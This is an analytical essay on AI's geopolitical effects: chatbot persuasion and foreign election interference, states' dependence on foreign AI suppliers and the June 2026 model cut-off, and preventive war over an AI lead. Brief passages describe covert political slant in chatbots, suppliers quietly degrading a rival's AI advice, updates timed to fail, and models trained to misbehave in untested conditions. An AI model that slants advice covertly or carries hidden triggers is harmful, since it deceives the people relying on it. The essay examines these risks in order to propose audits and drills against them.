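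Weakening a conviction may also be easier than building one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a trial that used AI to try to make people either more or less sure of their existing views. The AI made them less sure, for up to 21 days, but never more sure. This fits Fearon's expectation that AI will produce distrust and division more readily than agreement. A leader that only wanted its rival to hesitate in a crisis could use this effect, but one that wanted the rival's public to demand a concession would need to create conviction.

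### What foreign interference has done to elections

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats and independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month before the election, the average user saw 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

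Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Their study was not an experiment, and it covered only Twitter, not the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. According to *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, Reason's review of a book by the political scientist Dov Levin, he estimates that without the leaks Hillary Clinton would have won the popular vote by 2 more points, enough to carry the states that decided the election. The two findings are compatible, because the leaks reached voters through the ordinary news they were already reading.

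Levin's (2017) *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia intervened in 117 elections between 1946 and 2000, about one in nine of the competitive national elections he examined. On average, these interventions raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points. In Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, open interventions added about 5.4 points and secret ones about 2.3, an effect too small to rule out chance. Secrecy thus seems to have weakened interference long before chatbots. Levin's explanation is that an intervener has to limit its help to keep it hidden.

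These averages probably overstate what a state could achieve in any election it chose. Great powers intervened mostly in close races, and only where a significant local party wanted their help and could tell them what voters would accept. They could rarely create such a party themselves. Interference can also backfire. In countries' founding elections, the favoured side lost an average of 6.7 points because of it, according to *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a chapter in Levin's book.

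Open interventions in elections often relied on promises and threats more than on argument. Days before Yugoslavia's election in 2000, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if President Slobodan Milosevic lost. Levin estimates that without American help the opposition would not have won outright in the first round. A state made rich by AI could offer voters much more, so an economic lead might change more votes than a better chatbot.

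### AI-assisted operations so far

States are already using AI for propaganda. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that the three countries have planned propaganda campaigns with ChatGPT and Claude. *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (NV, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Russia had begun new online operations, some with AI-generated disinformation. Much of the public evidence comes from threat reports by technology companies and independent monitors. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes these reports as offering a glimpse of changing tactics.

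One case suggests how such an operation could overcome the problem of reach. On 20 October 2026, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is paying attention and somewhat trusts the answer, whereas most people scroll past a stranger's post. None of these reports measures how many votes changed, so they provide evidence of effort and falling costs but don't show that the operations succeeded.

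### From reach to votes

A rough formula combines the steps:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × immediate effect × share of the effect left on polling day

The table assumes that a 4-point rise in support for a candidate means that 4 in every 100 people reached switch their vote to that candidate. This is a high estimate, since many people could warm to a candidate without switching. The table also assumes that nobody argues back. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

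| Scenario | Reached | Immediate effect (points) | Effect left | Change in vote share (points) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voter in 100, a month before the election | 1% | 4 | 40% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One voter in five, a month before | 20% | 4 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| One voter in five, on the last day | 20% | 4 | 100% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Every voter, with an effect as large as on policy, a month before | 100% | 10 | 40% | 4 | 8 |

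The same arithmetic applies to covert persuasion. The 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues found already allows for people the chatbot missed and for the effect fading. If a fifth of voters used a covertly persuasive chatbot, and it moved votes as easily as it moved views on basic income, the margin would change by 0.4 points.

Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 points. An open conversation with one voter in five would have been enough to reverse that result if it took place on the last day, but not a month earlier. A foreign state could therefore swing a close election if it controlled an assistant that many voters used and acted late. The effect in the last row would decide most competitive elections, but only if every voter had a long political conversation with a rival's AI. Domestic parties would also have persuasive AI by then, and where both sides reached the same voters, much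 of the effect would cancel out.

### From an election to a policy

A state that swings another country's election gets a friendlier government there, but far less than control of the country. The new government still has to deal with courts, a legislature, an army and perhaps coalition partners. Democracies' foreign policies also tend to stay fairly stable when power changes hands. Voters can reverse the result at the next election, by which time most of the persuasion will have faded, and if the interference has been exposed, the opposition can campaign on it.

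Levin's finding about local partners also limits what persuasion could achieve. Many countries have a party that would like closer relations with a given great power, and a foreign state can help that party win, but few have a significant party that wants to give up territory or disband the army. Persuasion would have to create almost all of the support for such policies, and none of the experiments comes close to showing that it could.

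An election could have permanent effects if the winner then rigged or abolished later ones. Persuasion would have helped the winner take office, but repression at home would keep the new government in power, and that government might stop obeying its foreign patron once it no longer needed help.

### Persuading leaders and officials

Trials on the public are a poor guide to how AI would affect a minister, because officials know their subject and have colleagues whose job is to find mistakes. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, though it shrank only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

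Other differences make officials more exposed. An official who asks a foreign AI system for advice gives it the opportunity to persuade that the covert chatbot lacked. The official may ask again every day, so the effect has little time to fade. Staff can check facts, but advice can mislead by presenting only some of the true ones. The supplier also has to sway only a few people.

Suppose five officials decide by majority whether to recommend a concession, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of favouring it.

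| Who uses the slanted adviser | Chance that the group recommends the concession |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16% |
| One official | 19% |
| All five | 32% |

In the table, slanted advice raises an official's chance of favouring the concession to 40 per cent, a shift similar in size to those in trials on the public. The size of the shift is a guess, because nobody has run such a trial on real officials. If all five officials rely on the same adviser, this modest shift doubles the chance of a concession. A ministry would probably examine a decision to surrender territory far more closely than a routine one, so this kind of influence should work best on many small choices.

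### Open and closed political systems

Foreigners can easily reach the public in an open society by advertising, posting and selling chatbots there, and elections turn public opinion into policy. But citizens also hear many competing views, and journalists and opposition parties have good reason to expose foreign interference.

A closed state can block foreign platforms and punish people who get around the block. It also has no competitive elections, so a change in public opinion can affect what the state does only if it leads to unrest or spreads to the ruling circle. Milosevic's Yugoslavia was between the two types. It held an election he could lose, but he accepted defeat only after mass demonstrations.

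A closed state may be more vulnerable to persuasion of its ruling circle, because fewer people make the decisions and subordinates may be afraid to contradict a leader who has taken bad advice from an AI. Such a state can reduce the danger by using only domestic AI, though most smaller autocracies, unlike China, are unable to do this.

If a no-attack commitment allowed persuasion, democracies would be more exposed to it than authoritarian states. An authoritarian government could use AI to campaign among a democracy's voters while blocking the democracy's chatbots at home. The democracy could restrict foreign AI too, but that would make it less open.

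### Defences

Blocking the foreign AI service is the most direct defence, and a country with good AI of its own can do this without losing much. In a country without one, citizens and companies would lose a useful service, so the government might delay blocking it.

Telling people that a message comes from AI seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinion by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. A warning that a message comes from a rival government might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

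Such warnings depend on someone tracing the source. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the American federal government, the states and industry. *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the federal government has also scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation. Meanwhile, AI is making influence operations cheaper.

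Audits look more promising. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders send the chatbot the same questions over time and watch for a political slant. The auditors would not need to see inside the model or know its aims. A careful supplier could evade these audits by slanting answers only for selected users, such as officials in one ministry, so governments would have to run the audits from their own accounts.

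If a suspicious ministry consults a second AI model, that model has to come from an independent supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that when everyone has access to the best persuasive AI, power may pass to the companies that build it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A government that bought both models from the leading state would gain little protection. Even independent models can make the same error, as Google's and Microsoft's tools did over the Talarico video. Comparing their answers will not reveal a falsehood that a rival has planted in sources both models use.

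## Whether a rival could escape dependence in time

A government that distrusts a foreign AI system can stop using it only if it has a replacement. It also needs one if the supplier cuts off access. Hirschman's theory explains why this dependence gives the supplier influence, but the influence is decisive only if the damage from losing access becomes unbearable before replacements arrive.

### The race in numbers

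Suppose a cut-off would reduce a country's output by a share D if the country had no reserves and no substitutes. Substitutes then arrive at a steady pace and close the gap after T months, while reserves cover the whole gap for the first R months. The total loss, measured in months of output, is

D × (T − R)² / (2T)

| Output at risk (D) | Time to replace (T) | Reserves (R) | Total loss, as a share of a year's output |
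|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 months | None | 10% |
| 10% | 24 months | 12 months | 2.5% |
| 50% | 24 months | None | 50% |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months | 12.5% |
| 50% | 3 months | None | 6% |

Reserves that last half the replacement time cut the loss by three-quarters, because half the substitutes are in place when the reserves run out, so the shortage starts half as large and lasts half as long. The total loss depends as much on how quickly a country recovers as on how much output it loses at first. A country that loses half its output but recovers within three months loses less in total than one that loses a tenth and takes two years to recover.

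The formula treats all losses as money, which is wrong for a few services. A country can survive a year of lower income, but a month without electricity or payments could bring down its government. For those services, the country needs a working backup before the service fails.

### Gas, rare earths and chips

Russia supplied 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year it reduced the flow through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, and stopped it in September. By then, wholesale gas prices had exceeded ten times their level of a few years earlier. Europeans burned less gas, filled their storage and imported liquefied gas by ship. Germany opened its first terminal for it that December, about ten months after deciding to build one. The EU's economy almost stopped growing in 2023 but did not collapse. Russia lost most of its best gas market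 without winning any concession, and the EU kept arming Ukraine.

Europe got through the dangerous period in one winter, but it has still not replaced all its Russian gas. h.ua's *ЄС повністю відмовиться від російського газу до кінця 2027 року* (2026) reports a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who put Russia's share of gas imports at 12 per cent after four years. A ban on Russian liquefied gas starts on 1 January 2027. Caldero's *EU Russian Gas Phase-Out 2027 Explained* (2026) reports that the wider phase-out is now law, with final deadlines late that year. Meanwhile, Europe has been buying more Russian gas, as Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported in July. Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026) gives the bill as of December. Part of that bill reflects higher prices. Von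 der Leyen said that gas in Europe had become 140 per cent more expensive since the end of February, and she put the extra cost of imported fossil fuels since the start of the Iran war at €100 billion. Europe escaped one supplier's control by replacing Russian pipeline gas with shipped gas, but the change exposed it to shocks in the world market.

China has a tighter hold on rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into powerful magnets. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including two that are critical for magnets in electric cars and missiles. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that May because it ran short of magnets. In October, China announced much wider controls,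 which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, but it paused them after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs until 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licence requirement remains in force.

In return, the United States let companies sell chip-design software to China again in 2025, and later suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed firms. China won more with a brief shortage than Russia did with a severe one. It asked for much less, mostly the removal of measures that Washington had only just introduced, and it could restore the supply as soon as Washington agreed. China can still threaten to restrict supplies. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*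 (2026) reports that China has paused a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, and that its ban on sales to the American military continues. Replacing Chinese magnets will take years. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the American mining company MP Materials to help pay for a large magnet factory, then planned for 2028.

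The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. In January 2026 Washington loosened the controls for one powerful chip, the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, without explaining why. By then China was also restricting imports to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power.

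Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) argue that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to print that whether or not it is true. The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence, because China is accepting a shortage now to avoid worse dependence later.

Chinese companies have also rented access to American chips they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes data centres in Southeast Asia that sold computing time to Chinese technology companies. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and made it harder for data centres anywhere to give Chinese companies remote access. Four years into the controls,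 the United States was still closing gaps in them, and China had not fully replaced American chips.

| Supply | Share controlled | Loss caused | Concession won | Time to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian gas to the EU | 45% of imports | Severe price shock and a year of near-zero growth | None | One winter to get through the crisis, nearly six years to finish |
| Chinese rare earths | Over 90% of refining | Brief factory closures | Relief from recent American trade measures | At least three years for a large new source of magnets |
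| American-controlled AI chips | Most of the advanced ones | Less computing power, though Chinese models still compete with some American ones | None apparent; the main aim was to slow China down | More than four years so far |

None of these suppliers won anything close to a vital concession, but their targets were China, the United States and the EU, the economies best able to absorb a loss. The cases show little about what would happen to a country with no industry of its own to fall back on.

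### When the supply is AI itself

Chips that a country has already installed keep working for years after a supplier cuts it off, and stored gas lasts for part of a winter. But a company that uses an AI model over the internet loses the model as soon as the supplier ends access.

The United States showed in June 2026 how fast users can lose access to an AI model. According to Cody (2026), *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, because officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. That evening Willison (2026), a programmer, was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute. He got a reply at 9.57 pm Eastern time and an error message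 at 9.59.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as Washington's first use of what some had called a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. The immediate damage was limited because users had alternatives: 9to5Mac reported that new sessions would run on each user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a cut-off can work, but not of how well it can coerce, because Washington was not trying to get anything from a foreign government.

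Cody argues that such controls cannot last because a trained model, unlike a chip, is a file that can cross a border in seconds. This is true of a model whose weights are public or stolen, but Anthropic's customers never had the file. They sent requests to computers that Anthropic controlled, and the cut-off took effect the same evening. Cody's stronger argument is that comparable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, remained on sale.

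That protection is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI is also American. DW reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A foreign bank that spreads its work across five American AI companies still depends on one government. The substitution formula should therefore use the combined share of all suppliers that one government can order to stop.

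Foreign users also had some accidental protection in June, because Anthropic could not exclude them without excluding Americans. If suppliers start checking every user's identity, a government could cut off one country, or one ministry, with almost no harm to its own citizens.

A supplier could also make the service worse without withdrawing it. It might send a rival's requests to a weaker model or slow its answers, and the rival might blame its own staff. Quiet changes could also do more than slant advice. An AI system that schedules maintenance for a power grid could leave too little spare capacity for the coldest week of winter, and a bank's system could become slightly worse at recognising fraud. These cases are hypothetical, but they require only the control a supplier already has.

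Replacement also takes longer the more a country has used AI. A tax office that adopted AI last year can probably return to its old methods, since the people who knew them still work there. After ten years most of those people will have left, and if the AI were cut off, the office would have to recruit and train new staff or quickly adapt to another model. T can therefore grow for years while the service works well.

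### The Pentagon and its own supplier

The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars the armed forces and their contractors from using its models.

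On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

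In August, a federal court in California took a very different view of a parallel designation. Its *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and that the government's conduct was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". The Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with the company right after acting against it, and the government was still discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The appeals ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Anthropic requested on 13 October.

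The dispute is therefore evidence that a military dislikes depending on a supplier that can refuse its requests, even one subject to its own country's laws. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon feared sabotage. The Pentagon was also able to exclude Claude because other American companies sell similar models. A foreign ministry that relied on Claude would have the same worry and fewer remedies. The American government had suggested it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct domestic companies, but no foreign government has a comparable power over Anthropic.

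### Purchase, contract and hidden access

A state can gain control of a rival's vital services by buying the companies that run them, supplying them under contract, or secretly gaining access to them. A no-attack commitment would apply differently to these three methods.

| Method | Example | Would the rival notice? | Would the promise probably cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buying the company that runs the rival's data centres | Yes, and it could block the sale | No |
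| Contract | Running a bank's AI under an agreement that the supplier can end | It knows about the contract but may not notice changes to the model | It would cover an update that wrecks equipment, but probably not withdrawal or slanted advice |
| Hidden access | Secret code that can take over the controls of a power grid | Only if it finds the code | It would cover using the code to cause damage, but mere possession only if the text says so |

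An AI supplier could use an ordinary contract to gain the same power as hidden access. The supplier has to update its models, and the customer agrees to this. An update could make the software that balances a power grid fail on a chosen day, just as a secret back door could, but it would arrive through a channel that inspectors would consider normal. A ban on hidden access would therefore leave much of the danger in place. A customer is safer if it runs the model on its own computers and tests each update before installing it, though testing might miss a fault that appears only on a particular date.

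### What each escape would achieve

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the quickest replacement for a withdrawn AI service. No supplier can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own machines. The copy will fall behind newer models, though, and its developer may have trained it to behave badly in circumstances that the hospital never tests. Running the copy also requires chips, which a country has to acquire before the crisis.

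A country that normally rents foreign AI can keep an older, weaker model ready on local machines as a stockpile. This stockpile is R in the formula, and it lasts as long as the model can do the essential work. Keeping such a model costs much less than matching the leader.

Europe has begun to consider something more ambitious. Days before the June cut-off, the EU announced a European Technological Sovereignty Package meant to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese technology, according to *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*. The cut-off then brought more support. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warns that cutting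 off foreigners' access to services is becoming normal, and proposes measures to make Europe more autonomous.

Autonomy on the leader's scale would be expensive. In November, Xinhua reported von der Leyen as saying that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion, and that technological sovereignty more broadly would need at least €500 billion. Furman estimates that the United States spends $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment. The seven centres would cost about two weeks of that spending, and €500 billion is about eight months of it.

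To resist pressure, Europe needs enough AI capacity to keep hospitals, banks and grids working, which is a much smaller task than matching the United States. But Europe cannot build even that quickly with money alone. Clancy and Naugle point out that a country's AI capacity can grow only as fast as its scarcest input allows. Chips, electricity, water and skilled workers take different lengths of time to obtain, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power stations. They would also measure sovereignty by the share of the leading models in each generation that a country controls. If Europe filled its new computing centres with foreign models, it would score well on computing power but badly on this measure. The centres would probably also use chips designed in America, so they would protect Europe better against the withdrawal of a model than against a halt in chip sales.

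Countries that cannot afford this could share the cost of a common model and data centres. Each would depend on its partners, but as long as no single country hosted all the machines, several governments would have to agree to cut off a member.

Nationalisation is the last resort, and it works only on what is inside the country. Germany took over the gas importer Uniper in 2022, after the company lost its Russian supply and had to buy replacements at ruinous prices. The takeover kept gas flowing to customers but did not produce any. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would get the building and the chips, but not the engineers abroad or any future updates. The owner might have encrypted the model's weights so that nobody else could use them. The seized chips could still run an open-weight model, perhaps within weeks, but the seizure would make foreign companies hesitate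 to build data centres in that country.

### Great powers and small states

For China and the United States, losing the other's supplies would be harmful but not decisive. Both have strong AI companies, and each can retaliate, as China did with rare earths in 2025. This would change if one let its AI industry wither, or if the other's models got so far ahead that no substitute could do the same work. Simulations of denial strategies suggest that chip controls alone would rarely stop a determined AI power, but they model growth and don't test whether services such as hospitals could keep running.

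Europe's position could change more. Losing two new models in June was a nuisance, but if foreign AI did half of Europe's work and took two years to replace, a cut-off would lose Europe half a year's output under the formula, far worse than anything Russia inflicted. Local models that could do all of that work for a year would reduce the loss to an eighth of a year's output. The June cut-off warned Europe early and did fairly little harm, but buying capacity now means paying for something that foreign companies still provide more cheaply.

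Small states have one advantage in that they need little computing power. If the United States cut off a country of five million people, China could probably supply what it needed, and might be eager to. The country would then rely on China instead. Its bargaining position depends on having two rival potential suppliers.

A cut-off could be decisive against a small state if nobody else were able or willing to replace the service. The leader's models might be the only ones good enough, or the leader might control the chips on which other countries run theirs. The American rule of November 2026 moves towards such control over chips, since it also makes it harder for data centres in other countries to serve Chinese customers. A similar rule aimed at a small state could leave it with no lawful supplier outside China. If its grid and payments also relied on the service, and it had no local backup,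 its government might have to give in within days, even on a vital matter. A chokepoint is unlikely to have that effect on a great power as long as it has working AI of its own.

### A drill for a cut-off

Governments could measure their dependence by deliberately switching off foreign AI. In a safe version, a few hospitals, a bank, a ministry and a grid operator would lose access for a week chosen by the organisers, with staff ready to restore it if anyone were in danger. All the suppliers from one country would have to be switched off together, since testing them one at a time would hide the danger that appeared in June. To estimate D, R and T, the organisers would record how much work stopped, how long the backup lasted, and how many days it took to restore nine-tenths of normal service.

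Some of the data may already exist. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when they lost access and what substitute they used. Regulators could ask companies for these records. The records would probably understate the danger, because other American models remained available.

A second exercise would test whether users notice when a system's advice gets slightly worse. A trusted team would degrade one system's advice without telling its users, in a copy of their workplace where mistakes would hurt nobody, and count the days until someone noticed. A ministry would have little to fear from this kind of manipulation if its staff noticed within a week, but if they never noticed, they would see no reason to look for another supplier.

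A single drill would show whether a country could cope now, and yearly drills would show whether its dependence was growing, since T would rise as experienced staff left and old procedures disappeared. If a vital service regularly failed before its backup was working, the country would be exposed to a decisive cut-off even if the supplier had never threatened one.

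## Whether rivals would go to war over a peaceful lead

A government might attack a rival if it learned that it could not survive being cut off, and wanted to act before that happened, or if it saw the rival steadily outgrowing it. Either would be a preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The leader can provoke such a war without threatening anybody, so war could still break out even if the leader kept its commitment not to attack.

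### Why states fail to make a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually a peaceful bargain that both sides should prefer. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute a prize worth 10, and a war would do damage worth 1 to each of them. Each can expect 4 from fighting, which is half the prize minus the damage. Any division that gives each state more than 4 is better for both than war.

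James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason states fight is that they misjudge each other's strength, partly because both have reason to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. A state that is about to become much stronger can offer an even split today, but next year it will be able to demand more, and no court can hold it to its offer. Its rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still even. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war work this way, and that the shift in power has to be large and fast to cause war.

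In both accounts, the declining state fears what the stronger one will later take by force or threat of force. A perfectly kept no-attack commitment removes that fear, but the leader still cannot credibly promise to share what it will gain peacefully.

### When a follower would attack a leader that keeps its word

Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, and states value each period at 0.9 of the one before. The whole stream is then worth 10. Fighting now still gives the declining state 4. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole of this period's 1. After that it receives whatever share q of the prize peaceful competition leaves it, so waiting is worth at most

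1 + 0.9 × 10q = 1 + 9q

The state fights if this is less than 4, which happens when q is below one-third. A costlier war lowers the threshold.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of fighting now | It fights if its future share will be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | Never |
| 6 | −1 | Never |

A state that expects nuclear retaliation belongs at the bottom of the table, however bleak its peaceful future.

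The no-attack commitment can prevent war by itself, but only if the follower cares enough about what it protects. Suppose the follower values its own territory and independence at 4 of the 10 and fully trusts the leader not to touch them. Its future share then cannot fall below 40 per cent, so it never fights, even if it loses every ally and every export market. If it values territory and independence at only 2, it fights when it expects to keep less than a sixth of everything else.

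Treating the prize as fixed makes more sense in some disputes than in others. Influence over a neighbouring country is roughly fixed because one state's gain is the other's loss, but wealth can grow. If the prize would grow tenfold in peace and war would stop that growth, the follower would wait rather than fight for any expected share above about 3 per cent. A government that wants richer citizens therefore has a strong reason to tolerate a faster-growing rival, but this reason doesn't apply to one that wants to remain a leading power, because growth cannot increase the number of leading powers.

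### Why the speed of the lead matters

The one-third threshold treats the future as settled after a single period. In practice a lead builds up over many years, and the follower can always wait another year and fight then. If its chance of winning is p now and p′ next year, the leader has to concede at least this much of the current year's prize to keep the peace:

10p − 9p′ − 0.1

In the earlier example, two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of output. If the leader initially grows at 3 per cent a year, its lead takes about three decades to become overwhelming. If the follower's chance of winning a war equals its share of output, the concession needed to prevent an attack is between roughly 0.3 and 0.4 in every one of those years, so the leader can make it throughout. The follower ends with almost nothing, but attacking is never better for it than waiting.

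Now suppose everything happens ten times as fast. The follower's share drops from 31 to 14 per cent in the third year alone. Keeping the follower at peace through that year would take a concession of 1.7, but the prize yields only 1, so the follower attacks, even though the leader's final advantage is the same as in the slow case.

These numbers are invented, and wealth does not translate so neatly into military strength. But the comparison suggests that a no-attack commitment would be safest if growth is modest, as most economists expect, and least safe if there is an intelligence explosion.

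### The case that rivals would act

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that great powers will act against any one of them that races to superintelligence. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that states will fear for their survival and respond with cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. It resembles nuclear deterrence in that each state refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

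Sabotage is more tempting than war because the follower loses less by attempting it. Suppose the follower loses 0.5 by attempting an operation, including the risk of escalation, and success would restore an even split. A follower that otherwise expects a fifth of the future prize gains 2.7 from success (0.9 × (5 − 2)), so it would try if its chance of success were above 19 per cent. It would go to war only if the damage it suffered from war were less than 2.2.

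Even successful sabotage may only delay a leader. Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and continued to expand its nuclear programme. A follower that sabotaged a training run might gain some months, but would then have to repeat the sabotage against a leader that was watching for it.

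Katzke and Futerman explain why a follower might risk a limited attack even on a nuclear power. Neither side wants a nuclear war, so the follower may expect the leader to limit its response too. Non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to bring full retaliation. They allow for three exceptions to this danger: the rivals do not realise what superintelligence would mean, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can win. They consider secrecy close to impossible at the scale required. The last exception implies that a narrow lead is safer than a wide one, since a follower that still hopes to catch up has less reason to attack.

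Katzke and Futerman's argument fits a research lead better than an economic one. They assume the military advantage would arrive in a sudden leap, so the follower would have a particular project to destroy and a deadline for destroying it. They also point out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up militarily. A follower facing that kind of economic lead could not restore the balance by destroying a single target.

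Rivals may not distinguish between an economic lead and a military one. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written about democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and about an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up. A Chinese official who read that would have little reason to assume that an American economic lead would not become a military one.

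American analysts have also considered attacking first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, for the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. The options include military strikes on Chinese data centres (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. He recommends only that officials study the question. But the United States is currently ahead, and a state that was behind would have more reason to study it. Attacks on data centres are also no longer unthinkable, since Iran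 bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

### The case that they would wait

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes from the later RAND version: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Under this framework, leaders have reason to attack only if they expect a large and lasting loss of power, believe force would prevent it, believe they can avoid a general war, and expect the stronger rival to prey on them.

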